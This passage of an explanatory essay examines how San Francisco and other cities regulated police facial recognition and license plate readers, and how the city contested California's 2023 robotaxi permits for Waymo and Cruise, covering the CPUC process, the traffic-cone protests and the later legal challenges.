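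Secure Justice, which Hofer runs and which campaigns for these laws, took the absence of disciplinary action in the seven jurisdictions as a sign that staff were following the rules. That was too generous, because San Francisco was one of the seven, and its officers had by then requested the outside searches that the Post later reported.

### Wrongful arrests and effects on crime

By May 2024, facial recognition had contributed to the wrongful arrests of at least seven Americans, six of them Black, according to lawsuits MacMillan reviewed. Police seldom disclose facial recognition searches, so there may well be others. The known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches, but ordinary checking might have prevented each one.

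Facial recognition software can score well in accuracy tests and still make such errors. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) notes that the software outperforms many traditional forensic methods on high-quality images. But the pictures Philadelphia police released in public appeals were often dark, blurred or taken from an angle. An officer must also choose among the candidates the software returns, and may pick the wrong one.

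Detroit, where three people sued after misidentifications, kept facial recognition but tightened the rules. One of the three was Robert Williams, whose arrest campaigners had publicized during Boston's vote. He received $300,000 in a 2024 settlement, which also led to new police policies requiring other evidence that links a suspect to the crime. Detroit police ran nine searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. An advocate quoted by BridgeDetroit welcomed the drop but said the right number was zero. The settlement also called for an audit of past cases back to 2017, which would be useful in a city with a ban too.

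*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that facial recognition reduces crime. It used data on 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Police departments adopted the technology at different times, so the study could compare changes in crime after adoption with changes in cities that had not adopted it. Felony violence and homicide fell more in the adopting cities, and most in those that adopted early. The study found no sign that the technology widened racial disparities in arrests for violent offenses.

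This design removes fixed differences between cities, but not everything else that changed when a department adopted the software. A department that buys facial recognition may also be hiring analysts or installing cameras, which could reduce violence by themselves. An earlier study by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, was less favorable on race. It compared 1,136 cities and linked police use of facial recognition to higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. It is weaker evidence about cause because it covered only 2016.

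*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, tested whether bans affected crime by comparing eight Massachusetts cities and towns that passed them with the rest of the state. Most types of crime showed no statistically significant change. Vandalism rose by about four incidents per 100,000 residents a month, but the margin of error included zero.

Eight bans are too few to settle whether the bans affected crime. Taliaferro's estimate of their effect on robbery was almost exactly zero, with a margin of about one robbery per 100,000 residents a month either way. The state average was 3.3, so Taliaferro could have missed a change of nearly a third. The results are still evidence against any claim that bans caused a large, general rise in crime. The thesis also corrects what Boston's council understood in 2020, when the police said they did not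 use facial recognition. It cites records obtained by the ACLU that documented numerous uses by Boston detectives before the ban.

### License plate readers, federal agencies and private cameras

By 2026 much of the local fight had moved to license plate readers, cameras that photograph passing cars and record the time and place of each sighting. Police can use these records to track someone around a city without an image of the person's face. Many police departments get the cameras from Flock Safety, and searches of the data can extend far beyond the city that collected it.

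*San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a routine police audit in May 2026 found 299 searches of the city's license plate database made on behalf of federal or out-of-state agencies over about a year. All of them had come through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the fusion center that had supplied the facial recognition lead in 2020. The police ended the center's access to the database. This response was stronger than the one to the five face searches, but it was also easier, because the city owned the database and could close it to an outside user.

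Councils also became more willing to stop the use of equipment they already had. New Bedford, Massachusetts, passed a temporary ordinance in September 2026 to keep its Flock cameras switched off. Councilor Shane Burgo said he wanted "tangible" regulation, not a permanent ban (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). On 16 November, San Diego's council voted to get rid of surveillance cameras (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). The council in Providence, Rhode Island, voted on 3 December to ban police from using Flock's license plate readers, but the mayor promised a veto (The Providence Focal, 2026, *Providence City Council Bans Flock License Plate Readers*).

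A city has less control over officers who work with federal agencies. Cities Today reported that San Diego's council exempted members of federal task forces from disclosing their use of surveillance technology after hearing that the city's police could otherwise no longer take part in the task forces. Most bans also don't cover private cameras, though the one in Portland, Oregon, does. In New York, which has no ban on police use, businesses and residential buildings have begun scanning faces and voices. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that advocates who fear for immigrants are backing bills to restrict this scanning.

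### Which rules held

Rules on what a police department may buy held up best. The officers MacMillan found in San Francisco and Austin were borrowing other agencies' software rather than buying their own. Buying software requires a contract, a budget and a signature from someone outside the detective's unit, but a detective can get a favor from a colleague in the next town just by sending an email. The bans in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley also required relatively little change from police, since Secure Justice notes that none was passed in response to a department's proposal to use the technology.

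Reporting rules worked when a department followed them, as San Francisco's annual report and plate-reader audit showed. Penalties were much weaker. San Francisco can avoid a lawsuit by correcting a violation within 30 days, but an unlawful face search takes only minutes, and there may be little left to correct by the time anyone learns of it. Excluding the resulting evidence would give officers a stronger reason to comply, because an unlawful search could then lose them the case. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out* found such a rule in only three localities' surveillance ordinances. Exclusion would not help if the match never appeared in the case file, so defendants would also need a right to be told about the search.

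## 2012 to August 2023: California permits robotaxis in San Francisco over the city's objections

In August 2023, state regulators let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, after the city had spent more than six months asking for limits. Waymo is a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise was then a subsidiary of General Motors. San Francisco could stop its police from buying facial recognition because the police work for the city, but it had no such authority over the two companies, which ran driverless cars on its streets under state permits.

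### Two permits from two state agencies

California's legislature passed its first law on driverless cars in 2012 and told the DMV to write safety rules for testing the cars and putting them into public use. The DMV approves each company's cars for an operational design domain, a set of conditions such as roads, speeds, hours and weather. Waymo's domain came to include San Francisco and part of neighboring San Mateo County, day and night, in rain and fog, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. These details come from the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's paid driverless service.

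A company that carries passengers also needs a permit from the CPUC. In 2018 the commission created pilot permits, which allow only free rides. In 2020 it created deployment permits, which allow fares. Each type has one version for cars with a safety driver, an employee who can take the wheel, and another for cars without one. In February 2022 the CPUC (2022) issued the first deployment permits for cars with safety drivers, to both companies. Cruise then got the first driverless deployment permit, which covered 30 cars on select streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

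The 2020 decision also set the requirements for applicants. A company needed a DMV deployment permit, at least 30 days of driving on California roads with a car typical of its fleet, a way to get passengers' consent to a driverless ride, and a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan explains, for example, how riders will find the right car, how they can reach the company during a trip and what it will do if someone threatens them. The commission declined to set performance targets. It also put off setting goals for congestion, curb use and public transit, according to SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), a filing by the city's transportation and planning agencies. A company could therefore meet every requirement even if its cars often blocked buses or fire engines.

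### Where the city could speak

Waymo applied on 12 December 2022 by advice letter, a filing that the commission decides through a simpler process than a full case. Staff check the letter against existing rules and draft a resolution, which the commissioners vote on.

San Francisco could protest the letter, comment on the draft and speak at public hearings. It could also take part in workshops and rulemakings, where the CPUC reconsiders its general rules. Only the commissioners could vote, and the governor had appointed all five, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive expansion of driverless robotaxis approved for San Francisco*. When Los Angeles asked the CPUC to let cities use permits to control how many robotaxis operated and where, the CPUC replied that it would not "delegate this authority".

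A protest could not reopen a question the commission had already decided or rest purely on policy objections. San Francisco's main complaint was that driverless cars were stopping in traffic. The city had noticed this problem only in 2022, so the 2020 decision contained no standard to measure it against. A workshop would have suited the complaint better. The commission had planned one to review the program's early results, but SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023) noted that more than a year had passed since then and asked staff to hold the workshop promptly.

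### The city asks for expansion in stages

The protest, dated 23 January 2023, came from the city's two transportation agencies and the Mayor's Office on Disability. They did not oppose paid driverless service. They praised Waymo for seeking the city's advice and for giving passengers walking directions to safe pickup points. Their objection was to a permit that left every later decision about hours, area and fleet size to the company. They proposed expansion in stages:

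- Waymo would start outside downtown and the weekday rush hours. It could expand into them after running a substantial service for several months without significantly disrupting streets or transit.
- The fleet would grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and then 400 cars.
- The company would publish its driverless mileage and the place and length of every unplanned stop in a traffic lane. The public would have at least 30 days to study the data before the commission approved an expansion.

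The Los Angeles transportation department and the California Transit Association also wrote with concerns, while 38 organizations and officials wrote in support. Waymo replied that San Francisco was trying to reargue settled questions, and that new facts such as unplanned stops did not belong in the advice-letter process. The commission's staff largely agreed, ruling that the city had no proper grounds for a protest and treating its filing as a "response". They still answered the city's arguments, but the draft resolution they released on 11 May contained none of the limits.

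### Blocked streets and missing data

The city had first learned of the problem in late May 2022, when managers noticed that people were calling 911 about driverless cars stopped in traffic, sometimes for minutes and sometimes hours. Callers described drivers going onto the sidewalk to get around them. Most of the reports that year were about Cruise. The city couldn't tell whether Waymo had fewer reports because its cars drove better or because they drove less, since the companies had redacted mileage figures from their public filings.

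When the city commented on the draft on 31 May 2023, it had more reports about Waymo. Reported incidents involving the two companies had risen from 24 in January to 87 in April, and those involving Waymo had risen from 5 to 30. In January, a Waymo car had driven into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. In April, another had blocked a fire truck's path in the Glen Park neighborhood. In May, a parking enforcement employee saw one continue along a transit-only lane past a sign requiring it to turn. The fire department had written 18 reports of the two companies' driverless cars interfering with its work.

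These counts depended on people calling or complaining. The city thought the counts missed most incidents, but they could also have risen because people had learned to report incidents. Waymo was expanding its driverless service at the time, so the increase does not show that its cars were getting worse. It still supports the city's case for expanding in stages, since a larger fleet with the same faults would block more streets.

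The city's estimate of Waymo's injury rate was much weaker. It counted two collisions with injuries in about 1.9 million miles between June and November 2022, or 104 per 100 million miles, compared with a national average of 80 injuries. The national rate would produce about 1.5 injuries over that distance, so a count of two is almost no evidence that Waymo's rate differed from the average. The CPUC added that another car had hit a stationary Waymo from behind in one collision, and that Waymo said its car had touched nothing in the other. Both Waymo cars had safety drivers.

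The same shortage of data weakened the commission's statement that Waymo had a "good safety record". Waymo had reported no injury collisions in California with nobody at the wheel, but the SFMTA pointed out that the commission had not explained how it would tell a good record from a poor one.

### Why the commission approved Waymo's permit

In Resolution TL-19144, the commission found that unplanned stops and pickups in traffic lanes create hazards for passengers and the public, and sometimes break traffic law. But it refused to add limits because the DMV had already approved Waymo's cars for the whole city at all hours and was responsible for judging whether a car could drive safely. San Francisco replied that the commission could allow less than the DMV had approved, because state law also made the commission responsible for public safety.

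Authority was split between the two agencies, and neither had decided how many driverless cars San Francisco's streets, buses and fire crews could cope with.

The commission also argued that an advice letter was the wrong place to make policy. Waymo had met the published requirements, and any new ones should come from a rulemaking open to everyone. This principle is reasonable, because applicants should be able to know the requirements in advance. Any new rules would apply to Waymo's permit too, and the commission could modify, suspend or revoke the permit at any time. But the commission could have written the new rules before it voted. It had started work on new data requirements on 25 May, and San Francisco asked it to finish them first. The city also cited a power line in Ventura County that the commission had approved through an advice letter. The commission had later withdrawn its approval,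 partly because the approval had not dealt with fire risk.

The commission's treatment of evidence is harder to defend. It acknowledged that its reporting rules might not reveal safety problems as they emerged. It collected no data on stops that blocked traffic, and had yet to rule on the companies' requests to keep other data confidential. Yet it dismissed the city's incident reports as "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change the outcome. It also turned down the city's request for an environmental review, partly because it needed data that the new service would generate. San Francisco therefore could not get the data it needed to argue against the expansion until after it had happened.

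The commission said, as Waymo had, that cities could still enforce traffic law. San Francisco replied that state law gave police no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation. The city could still describe such violations to the commission.

### The case for robotaxis

The 38 letters of support came from groups including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the American Council of the Blind, the San Francisco LGBT Community Center and several chambers of commerce. They expected robotaxis to make streets safer and to help older and disabled people get around. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, opposed the expansion but acknowledged that robotaxis have the advantage of never being drunk. When the commission postponed its vote, Waymo said each day of delay had "critical impacts on road safety", according to ABC7 News' *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco*.

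To support this argument, Cruise told the commission that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. If that was right, delaying the permits would allow injuries that the city's incident counts left out. But these were the company's own calculations. Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted for the permits, said in a CPUC (2023) press release after the vote that he believed the cars could make roads safer, but that "we do not yet have the data to judge" them against human drivers.

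Disabled people disagreed about the permits. The Los Angeles Times reported that several blind people spoke in favor, while several wheelchair users objected that the robotaxis could not carry wheelchairs and had no driver to help passengers in and out. Waymo sent wheelchair users a conventional accessible vehicle with a human driver instead. The city praised this but worried that robotaxis could put other accessible services out of business.

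### The August hearings

Opponents won a delay of about two months. Meanwhile, protesters had started disabling the cars with traffic cones. On the afternoon of 7 August, the commission held a meeting about the cars' effects on emergency crews. The meeting lasted four hours, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise, Waymo Face Pivotal Vote in San Francisco*. The companies spoke first, followed by officials from San Francisco and Los Angeles. Members of the public had to attend in person to speak, and their turn came near the end. The CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023) lists 20 members of the public.

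The commission had asked how often the cars stopped unexpectedly. Cruise said its staff had gone out to retrieve stuck cars 177 times between 1 January and 18 July, or about once every 11,500 miles. Two of those cases had involved emergency crews, who had got around the car. Waymo reported 58 retrievals in the first half of the year, but counted only trips with public passengers. Emergency crews had been present at four of those retrievals.

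Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson had 55 written reports of interference by robotaxis, five of them from the previous weekend. One crew had spent half an hour dealing with a single car. "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," she said, according to Mission Local's *SF cops firefighters vent prior to big vote on driverless car expansion* (2023). The secretary of the firefighters' union said he had seen stalled cars block ambulances carrying patients. Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner who ran the meeting, noted that none of the reported incidents had caused injuries.

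The company and city figures differed so much because they measured different things. Julia Friedlander of the city's transportation agency said that the city had recently reviewed a handful of incidents with the companies, and none had counted as a retrieval. For example, a car that delays a fire engine and then drives away does not need to be retrieved. In *CPUC Status Conference*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) put the number of reported incidents of all kinds at almost 600 since driverless service began. They could not say how many unexpected stops there had been, because the companies did not disclose it.

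Cruise also told the commissioners that they were not voting on how many cars could be on the road. Legally, this was correct. The vote changed only one row of this table, which follows the CPUC's account of the permits:

| Service in San Francisco | Cruise before the vote | Waymo before the vote | Both after the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour |
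| Free rides without a driver | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour |
| Paid rides without a driver | Limited areas, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Not allowed | Whole city, any hour |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine made a similar point in *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, writing that the city would have to explain why fares alone would cause an expansion. Free rides only cost a company money, so fares would likely give it a reason to add cars. According to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023), Waymo had 250 cars in the city, and Cruise had 300 at night and 100 by day. Cruise's chief executive had told investors in July that San Francisco could handle several thousand. Still, a cap on paid service would not by itself have removed the cars giving free rides that were already blocking streets.

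Mission Local (2023) reported that on 10 August the commissioners heard six and a half hours of public comment before they voted. Supporters of the companies filled the auditorium in yellow "Safety for All" shirts. Two union locals that had signed agreements with Cruise spoke in favor, while the Teamsters and the California Labor Federation warned about lost jobs. San Francisco's entire Board of Supervisors opposed the expansion.

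Shiroma asked her colleagues to wait until 1 November so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. She asked how those pressing for a vote would feel if a relative "was trapped in a burning building". The other three commissioners present voted to approve both permits, and the fifth was absent. One of the three, John Reynolds, dismissed the opponents' evidence as "anecdotal data analysis lacking sufficient rigor". He had been Cruise's lawyer until 2021 and had stayed out of votes on driverless cars for his first year on the commission. A co-author of California's political ethics law told Mission Local that Reynolds was legally free to take part.

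Waymo's permit covered all of San Francisco and set no limit on hours or fleet size. The city's objections had led to no new binding conditions. The commission had encouraged Waymo in the draft to be "thoughtful" about how it operated, and in the adopted version it said it expected Waymo to be thoughtful, "particularly with emergency responders". The commissioners also asked their staff for a report in three months. Friedlander credited the commission's attention with leading to "very, very positive" meetings between the city and the companies in the weeks before the vote, though she wished they had started much earlier. San Francisco asked the commission to put the permits on hold and later took it to court.

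## 2023 onwards: protesters stop driverless cars with traffic cones

On 5 July 2023, eight days before the CPUC was due to vote on the robotaxi permits, an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel announced a "Week of Cone". Its members had found that putting a traffic cone on the hood of an empty Waymo or Cruise car makes it stop until someone removes the cone. San Francisco's officials had spent months asking the state to limit the cars, but the protesters could stop one in seconds without permission.

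### The Week of Cone

Safe Street Rebel campaigns for walking, cycling and public transit. It had used street theater before, for example by blocking vehicles parked in the bike lanes on Valencia Street. An organizer told the technology blog Disconnect that the group discovered the new tactic by accident, when a few members on a mass bike ride saw a driverless car that a cone had disabled.

On the night of 8 July, a reporter from Mission Local went out with four members of the group, who stopped three cars in about an hour and a half. On their best night that week, they had stopped about ten. They sometimes stopped the same Cruise car more than once. In their experience, company staff could arrive within ten minutes to free a car. By late August the group had stopped dozens, according to *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), an NPR report published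 by KQED.

Safe Street Rebel offered its followers a "Fun Way" to fight back, by putting traffic cones on driverless cars, and a "Responsible Way", by giving public comment at the CPUC's meeting on 13 July. Some members of the Democratic Socialists of America's San Francisco chapter did both, according to California DSA.

### Why a cone stops the car

Neither company would tell NPR why cones stopped its cars. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as a sign of an emergency. Waymo said the group misunderstood how its cars work, but did not say what the misunderstanding was.

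The cars probably stop because their software is built to stop in uncertain situations. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that developers make driving software very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, a car may not drive normally even when the road is safe. Wan had studied open-source data rather than Cruise's or Waymo's own systems, so this is only indirect evidence about their cars. With no driver to get out and move the cone, an empty car has to wait for someone to come.

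Other people can exploit this caution without equipment. In an online experiment in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), people took the right of way from self-driving cars in a simplified driving scenario, but did so again much less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. Such punishment would be hard to use against a cone, because a car that moved off with a person standing at its hood would be far more dangerous than one that stayed put.

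### What the protesters wanted

The group wanted fewer cars of every kind, whoever or whatever was driving them. "We like to say that all cars are bad," the organizer told Disconnect. The group saw robotaxis as a threat to the city's goals on climate, transit use and traffic deaths, and as a means of surveillance. It also expected robotaxis to follow the pattern of Uber and Lyft, which had promised to reduce congestion. According to the organizer, a county report later attributed most of the city's new traffic to those two companies.

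Even if the CPUC had adopted the city's plan to expand in stages, it would not have met these demands, because the plan would still have ended with hundreds of robotaxis. The group also complained about the process, saying "we as a city did not consent to this", and many people who like cars could share that complaint. The organizer objected that nobody elects the commissioners, and said most residents did not know a vote was coming.

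Protesters in San Francisco had targeted technology companies in similar ways before. Manissa Maharawal, an assistant professor at American University who has studied these protests, told NPR about activists who burned rental scooters in front of one of Google's private commuter buses. Others had blockaded the buses or thrown scooters into San Francisco Bay. Maharawal said companies keep trying things out in the city "with very little input from anyone who lives here".

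Residents also raised the complaint about consent in comments to the state. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analyzes 325 comments the CPUC received about paid robotaxi service between February 2020 and August 2023. Most seemed to come from people who had encountered the cars on the street, not as passengers. They wrote about near misses, blocked traffic, cars that wheelchair users could not enter, and cameras. Some felt companies were using them as guinea pigs.

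Nordhoff argues that researchers should treat resistance as a possible sign of legitimate concerns, not as an obstacle to remove. The paper draws on wind farm research suggesting that local resistance is low when people share the burdens and benefits fairly, have an equal chance to take part in the decision, and trust the outsiders involved. San Francisco's residents could comment on the permits, but so could anyone else, and the CPUC was free to disregard their comments.

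The study's counts are less useful than its quotations. Nordhoff counted a sentence toward a theme only if it contained at least two words from a list. This method found no sentences about illegal driving, even though the study quotes several people who described cars running red lights or stop signs. The comments also don't show what San Franciscans in general thought, because people with a grievance are more likely to write, and in July 2023 Safe Street Rebel was urging them to.

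### Did the protest delay the vote?

Less than a week after the campaign began, the CPUC postponed its vote from 13 July to 10 August. Safe Street Rebel called this "a sign that our campaign is working". The timing is consistent with that claim, and the campaign had already drawn wide attention. One of the group's posts had received about 4.6 million views, and about 35 media outlets had asked for interviews.

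But this was the second postponement, and the first came before the campaign. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Public Agenda 3530* (2023), printed on 3 July, shows that the commission had already postponed the Waymo permit on 29 June. The August agenda, *Public Agenda 3531* (2023), lists both postponements for both companies, with Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma's name beside each date.

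Shiroma had her own reasons to wait. In May she had written that driverless cars were blocking traffic, transit and emergency crews, and she had ordered a workshop, held on 22 June, on new data requirements. The commission told ABC7 News only that a commissioner had asked for the July delay. Pete Bigelow, a reporter at Automotive News, thought the companies had not supplied enough data. SFist (2023), a local news site, attributed both delays to complaints from firefighters and police.

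The best evidence is the California Public Utilities Commission's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling Setting Status Conference/All Party Meeting* (2023), in which Shiroma called the August meeting on emergency crews. It cites letters from police and firefighters' unions and a Cruise car that had allegedly stopped in the way of crews responding to a mass shooting on 9 June. It does not mention cones or explain why the vote had moved, but it shows what Shiroma wanted to hear about before voting.

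The protest may have made it easier to ask for a second delay, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Complaints from emergency crews explain both delays, while the cones could explain only the second. The delay did not change the result, since the commission granted both permits in full on 10 August.

### Blocking streets to protest blocked streets

Cruise said that obstructing its cars "risks creating traffic congestion for local residents" and that it got in the way of free rides for late-night workers and food deliveries to people in need (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Waymo told Mission Local that the protest was vandalism and that it would report interference to the police. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, which was also opposing the permits, refused to endorse anything that might leave more driverless cars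 disabled on the streets.

This objection is serious because a car with a cone on its hood is the kind of unplanned stop that the fire department complained about. The protesters had rules to limit the harm, and tried to avoid stopping cars at bus stops or in the middle of intersections, or taking cones that marked real hazards. Broke-Ass Stuart, a San Francisco website, also lists rules against stopping cars that are on bus routes or have people inside.

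The rules did not always work. On the night Mission Local watched, the group stopped two cars in the middle of Steiner Street. It also tried to stop a Waymo whose dark windows hid a passenger, who swore at the group. Afterward the members agreed to call out "clear" once they were sure a car was empty. They had no similar way to check whether a fire engine would soon need the street.

The protest probably added little to the total disruption. The group had caused dozens of stops, most of them presumably short, while the city had counted almost 600 incidents. But San Francisco was using reports of stalled cars as evidence against the companies, and stalls caused by protesters could weaken that evidence. Anyone counting stops in July 2023 would have had to separate those caused by protesters from the rest.

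### Obstruction, damage and the law

Participants did not know whether they were breaking the law. They told Mission Local that the cones were "more edgy" legally than their earlier protests, and the San Francisco police did not answer the newspaper's question about whether coning was a crime. Because of this uncertainty, the group would speak to NPR only anonymously.

Avoiding property damage does not settle the question, since a person can obstruct a road without breaking anything. Blocking roads is an established form of protest in the United States, and legislators have responded to it. *Whose Streets?* (Savitzky and Cidell, 2022) examines anti-protest legislation alongside the privileges that the law gives to motorists. It focuses on highway occupations by racial justice activists, who block people who are driving. Protesters who stop an empty robotaxi do not hold up a motorist in that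 car, but they may hold up several behind it.

Prosecutors may not treat interfering with a driverless car as a crime if it causes no damage. Police in Denver believe that one man has trapped Waymo cars with traffic cones and his own Toyota, then thrown eggs at them, about 30 times since the company began offering rides in the city in September 2026. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* quotes a spokesman for the district attorney: "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Waymo disagrees, citing cleaning costs and cars it had to take out of service.

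*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Denver prosecutors are still collecting evidence of damage and looking for a legal way to make the man stop. Their view of Colorado law does not establish what California law allows in San Francisco. The man has also made no public demand, so it is hard to call what he does a protest, even though he also uses traffic cones.

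"We're not damaging anyone's property," a Safe Street Rebel organizer said, in a remark quoted by The Good Men Project. Tangermann lists Waymo cars that other people have set on fire during riots, covered in graffiti or left with slashed tires. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man accused of attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood, who faced possible vandalism charges, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

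Waymo uses the word "vandalism" for both placing a cone on a car and setting one on fire, which blurs a real difference, because only the cone can be undone. The difference shrinks when someone is in the car. A passenger cannot take the wheel and drive away from a hostile crowd, and does not know whether the people outside are holding a cone or a hammer. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes an attack in which a passenger was stuck inside the car and "in grave danger". The group's rule about empty cars therefore matters more than its rules about traffic.

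### What the protest achieved

The campaign's clearest success was publicity. Few residents had followed the dispute through advice letters and workshops, but anyone could grasp it at a glance from a picture of a car with a traffic cone on its hood. The original video disappeared from TikTok, which did not tell Taylor why, but copies kept spreading on other platforms. Some of the people who spoke at the August hearing may have come because of the cones, but the companies' supporters turned out too, so attendance is weak evidence of the campaign's effect.

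The group also cataloged hundreds of near misses and blunders by the two companies' cars over a few months, according to KQED. The group opposed the cars, and its count of failures could not show how often they failed per mile. The catalog was unlikely to persuade a commission that had dismissed the city's own incident reports as anecdotes.

No policy gains can be traced to the protest, and Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little impact on its fleet. A few people on bicycles could not seriously disrupt companies with hundreds of cars, and they could influence the commissioners only through public opinion, which was not binding. At the end of August, when both companies could charge for rides throughout the city, members of the group were still going out at night to stop the cars one at a time.

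## August 2023 to 2025: San Francisco challenges the robotaxi permits in court and in the legislature

San Francisco's lawyers tried to stop the robotaxi permits while protesters were stopping individual cars. After the CPUC approved the permits on 10 August 2023, the city could ask it to reconsider and then go to court. Neither step could give the city its own vote on robotaxis, which only the state legislature could grant.

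### The city asks for a pause

Six days after the vote, the city's two transportation agencies and its planning department asked the CPUC to suspend both companies' permits until it had considered a rehearing. The commission decides on such a stay by considering whether the applicant will suffer serious harm without it, whether the applicant is likely to win in the end, and which side has more to lose. A strong case on one point can make up for a weaker case on another.

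In its motion on Waymo, San Francisco (2023) relied mostly on the fire department's written reports about driverless cars, of which there were by then nearly 60. On 5 August, a Waymo car had driven into a fire scene at the Legion of Honor, an art museum, and stopped between the fire engine and a burning vehicle. Fire crews had to interrupt their emergency work to move it. Waymo cars had also twice stopped so close to a fire station's driveway that the engines could not get out. Waymo said it took ten minutes on average to retrieve a stuck car, and the fire chief said a fire can double in size in one minute.

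The city argued that a pause would hardly hurt Waymo, because the company could continue testing, keep all its driverless cars on San Francisco's streets and expand in other cities. This made the request modest, but it also weakened the city's claim of urgent harm. The cars in the fire department's reports were on the road before the vote, and a pause would have left them there. It could only have slowed the fleet's growth, though that growth might have been rapid, since Waymo had a waiting list of more than 100,000 people.

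Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson worried that companies with unlimited permits had no "incentive to remain at the table", according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023). Waymo's permit remained in force throughout the dispute.

### The application for a rehearing

The CPUC rehears a decision only if the applicant shows a legal error, not just to weigh the evidence again. In the application it filed on 11 September, San Francisco (2023) claimed that the commission had made errors of procedure, safety and environmental law.

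The procedural claim concerned Waymo's use of an advice letter, a simplified filing. The CPUC's rules reserve it for requests "expected neither to be controversial nor to raise important policy questions". The robotaxi permits had drawn hours of public comment and divided the commissioners. The commission had held a special meeting on emergency crews three days before the vote, but the city complained that the commission never formally considered the evidence from that meeting in deciding on the permit. The city also cited a 2017 case in which the CPUC moved a dispute about utility charges from an advice letter into a formal proceeding because the calculation was not straightforward.

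On safety, the city repeated that a state law on charter passenger carriers gave the commission its own duty to protect the public. It added that the DMV had approved Waymo's service area nine months before the vote, so the DMV could not have considered anything that happened in between. The city also said that if the commission's 2020 rules did not allow new conditions, the commission should have changed the rules before granting the permit.

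The environmental claim relied on the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires public agencies to study a project's possible environmental effects before approving it. These include congestion, air pollution and inadequate access for emergency crews. The city said the CPUC's plan to gather data first was the opposite of what the act requires. It pointed to a line of Cruise cars that had stalled in the North Beach neighborhood within two days of the vote. Cruise blamed a music festival for disrupting phone and internet networks. The city worried that a major emergency could do the same and strand many more cars just when fire crews needed the streets.

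The fire department had more than 75 reports of interference by the time the city applied for a rehearing, up from 55 reports five weeks earlier. The CPUC denied the application on 8 November and changed only the wording on environmental review in its resolution.

### The DMV suspends Cruise

By then Cruise had lost its driverless service for a different reason. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over with her underneath. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a safety driver. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging.

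Symon (2024) wrote in *CPUC Announces Expansion of Paid Robotaxis in Bay Area & LA* that the CPUC's decision to let Cruise expand "soon proved disastrous". The city's objections had won no limits on Cruise, but the DMV ordered all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road three weeks after the crash.

The suspension partly supports the CPUC's argument that it could leave road safety to the DMV, because the DMV did act when it judged the cars unsafe. But it acted only after a serious injury, and the city had wanted limits in advance. The city's evidence was about delays to fire crews and buses, which had not yet led to any proven injury. The DMV also depended on Cruise's account of the crash, just as the city had depended on both companies for figures on mileage and stops. The suspension set no standard on blocked streets for Waymo, which kept its permit and lost its main competitor.

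### Los Angeles and San Mateo County object to Waymo's expansion

San Francisco challenged Waymo's permit in the state Court of Appeal on 11 December 2023. Under state law, the environmental claims went separately to the California Supreme Court, where they were still pending in October 2024, according to the CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024).

Waymo moved to expand before the courts had ruled. On 11 January 2024, the DMV approved its cars for parts of Los Angeles County and more of the San Francisco Peninsula, the area south of the city. Eight days later, Waymo asked the CPUC to let it charge fares there. Under the 2020 rules, an expansion was even easier to approve than a first permit, because the commission's staff could decide it without a vote of the commissioners. The staff only had to check that Waymo's updated Passenger Safety Plan covered the required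 topics.

Five protests arrived, along with 81 letters of support. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) explains why the staff held that none of the protests stated proper grounds:

| Who protested | What they wanted | The staff's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
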